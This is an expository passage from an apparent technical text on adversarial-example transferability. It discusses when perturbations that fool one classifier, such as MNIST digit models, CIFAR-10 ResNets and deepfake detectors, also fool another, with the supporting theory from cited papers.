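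The theorem promises only that the shift fools the classifier on some inputs. On 3s and 7s, a shift of length 4 did much more than that:

| Model | Accuracy before the shift | Accuracy after the shift | Cosine Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 |

People could still read the digits, although some showed a faint trace of the other digit. The convolutional network had the highest cosine but lost the least accuracy. It didn't meet even the published condition, because its features didn't preserve the direction of the shift well enough. On the malware data, changing an average of fewer than 10 of the 1,000 features reduced a linear model's accuracy to 65% and a neural network's to 72%.

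### Accurate models that don't share attacks

An attack on one model may not affect another if the two use separate sets of pixels. Tramèr and colleagues show that attacks can also fail to transfer when both models have access to every pixel.

They trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of attacks of length 4 transferred between them. They then altered two pixels in the centre of every image so that the pixels had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign, either positive or negative, in 7s.

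The product of the two pixels now identifies the digit perfectly. The quadratic classifier can use this product, but the linear one has to rely on the rest of the image. If the pixels take the values 1 and −1, the 3s have (1, −1) or (−1, 1) and the 7s have (1, 1) or (−1, −1). When the two patterns in each class are equally common, both pixels average zero for both digits, so any weights on them contribute the same average score to each class.

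Both models were still easy to fool after retraining. Ordinary gradient attacks fooled the linear classifier, and flipping the sign of one of the two centre pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither attack transferred to the other model. Tramèr and colleagues describe flipping both pixels, but that would leave their product unchanged, so the attacker has to flip exactly one. Adding the two perturbations fools both models, so a shared perturbation still exists, but an attacker who knows only one model has no way to find it.

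The altered pixels are artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real data set behaves this way. Nakkiran obtained a similar failure on unaltered photographs, between networks with the same architecture, by changing the attack. The attack was designed to fool one ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 without fooling ten other ResNet18s. Each step reduced the sum of the first network's loss for a chosen wrong label and the others' average loss for the correct label. With each pixel limited to a change of 8/255, the attack fooled the first network on 98.6% of images but made a newly trained ResNet18 predict the chosen wrong label on only 0.8%. An ordinary attack transferred 52.1% of the time.

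The linear model with independent errors predicts this, because an attack that does not change the other networks' average score can exploit little except the first network's own error. Whether attackers find perturbations that transfer therefore depends on which attack they use.

### One function, two representations

Separately trained networks can have very different weights and still be fooled by the same perturbations. Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, trained pairs of convolutional networks on handwritten digits and varied the distance between their weights. That distance had no relation to how often attacks transferred. The features in a late layer were highly correlated between the two networks, and they conclude that each network's features are close to a linear transformation of the other's, plus a constant. When they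 added a training penalty on this correlation, far fewer perturbations transferred, with little loss of accuracy. The reduction was smaller for larger perturbations.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, analyse the extreme case, in which two networks compute exactly the same function. The first has an internal representation φ(x) with H numbers and a score w·φ(x). The second transforms the representation by an invertible matrix Q and adjusts its weights to compensate:

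(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x).

The scores are equal for every input, so any perturbation of the input has the same effect on both networks. But if the attacker adds the same perturbation δ directly to each network's internal representation, the first network's score changes by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ), which can be completely different. For example, suppose the representation consists of two numbers, which the second network stores in the opposite order, and the score depends only on the number that the first network stores first. Changing the first stored number then changes the first network's score but not the second's.

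To see how much of the effect usually transfers, let Q be a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The best attack of a given length on the first network's representation points along w. The second network's score then changes by a fraction

R = w·(Qw)/‖w‖²

of the change in the first. This is the cosine between w and a random direction, so its average is zero and its variance is 1/H. For H = 512, the standard deviation is 1/√512 ≈ 0.044, and the average size of R is about √(2/(πH)) ≈ 0.035. The attack typically keeps only about 3.5% of its effect, and half the time it moves the score the wrong way.

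The probability of a strong effect falls exponentially with H, but the effect's typical size falls only like 1/√H. Gupta and colleagues prove that |R| is at least t with probability at most 2e^(−(H−1)t²/2), although one of their headings says that the effect itself falls exponentially. For H = 512, the chance of keeping at least 20% of the effect is below 1 in 13,000.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation. In a ReLU network, reordering the hidden units leaves the function unchanged, but most rotations change it, because ReLU acts on each unit separately. The calculation still works with a random reordering in place of a rotation. If the weights in w average zero, R has an average of zero and a variance of 1/(H − 1).

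Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on ten ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10, which reached about 95% accuracy and differed only in their random seed. Using 20 images from one class, they computed a single perturbation that would make one, three, five or seven of the networks assign the images to a chosen wrong class. They added it to the pixels or to the representation at one of four layers, then tried it on other networks.

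Perturbations of the pixels worked about as well on other networks as on the networks used to compute them, or slightly less well. Perturbations of the representation also worked on the networks used to compute them, but they rarely transferred. The exceptions came from the first layer, perhaps because the representations have diverged least there. Neither a larger perturbation nor more surrogates improved transfer.

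The success of the pixel attacks is weak evidence about small perturbations, because the limit on each change ranged from 0.25 to 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest limit is about eight times the 8/255 that Nakkiran used, and the largest lets an attacker replace the whole image. The failure of the representation attacks is more informative, because they failed despite these large limits.

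Gupta and colleagues find the same pattern in language models, where attacks on the representation transfer between fine-tuned versions of one model but mostly fail between independently developed ones. A later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, also reports this failure for ImageNet classifiers.

### Two conditions for the guarantee

Linear separators of the same data share adversarial directions because they act on the same input coordinates and must put the same points in the same order, with every positive training point scoring above every negative one. The identity behind Theorem 4 uses both conditions:

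w·w* = Σ α_i y_i (w·x_i + b).

The left side is the effect of moving along w* only if w and w* use the same coordinates. The terms on the right are all non-negative only if w correctly labels the points that define w*.

The two networks of Gupta and colleagues rank all inputs identically, but an attack on the representation uses different coordinates for each network. If we compute w* from the first network's representation, the terms on the right contain the second network's weights multiplied by the first network's features. These products aren't the second network's scores for any training points, so they can have either sign.

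The quadratic classifier also breaks the condition on coordinates, because it isn't linear in the pixels. Both classifiers are linear in a larger set of coordinates that includes the products of pixels, with the linear classifier giving the products zero weight. If both label the training images correctly, Theorem 4 provides a shared direction in this larger space. But an attacker can change only the pixels, and there may be no pixel change that moves the products in the required direction.

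Two classifiers can also use the same coordinates but order the points differently. Suppose the input is a single number x, and one classifier outputs +1 when x is above 0 and the other when x is below 2. Both label x = 1 as +1. Lowering x below 0 flips only the first label, and raising it above 2 flips only the second, so no single direction flips both. Theorem 7 avoids this problem by covering only points that both classifiers label correctly.

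The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The shift between class means made the convolutional network misclassify about a quarter of the digits, even though that network isn't linear in the pixels. Even when the conditions hold, an attack computed on one separator can fail on another, as with A and B.

For trained networks, transfer depends on how the surrogate and target are related. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) attributes weak transfer from ordinarily trained networks to their reliance on narrow, model-specific cues, but finds that attacks can still transfer well between closely related architectures. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), which studies classifiers that detect faked media, sharing an underlying network mattered more for transfer than sharing pretraining and training data with one attack, but less with another. A low transfer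 rate may therefore reflect a poorly matched surrogate rather than a robust target.
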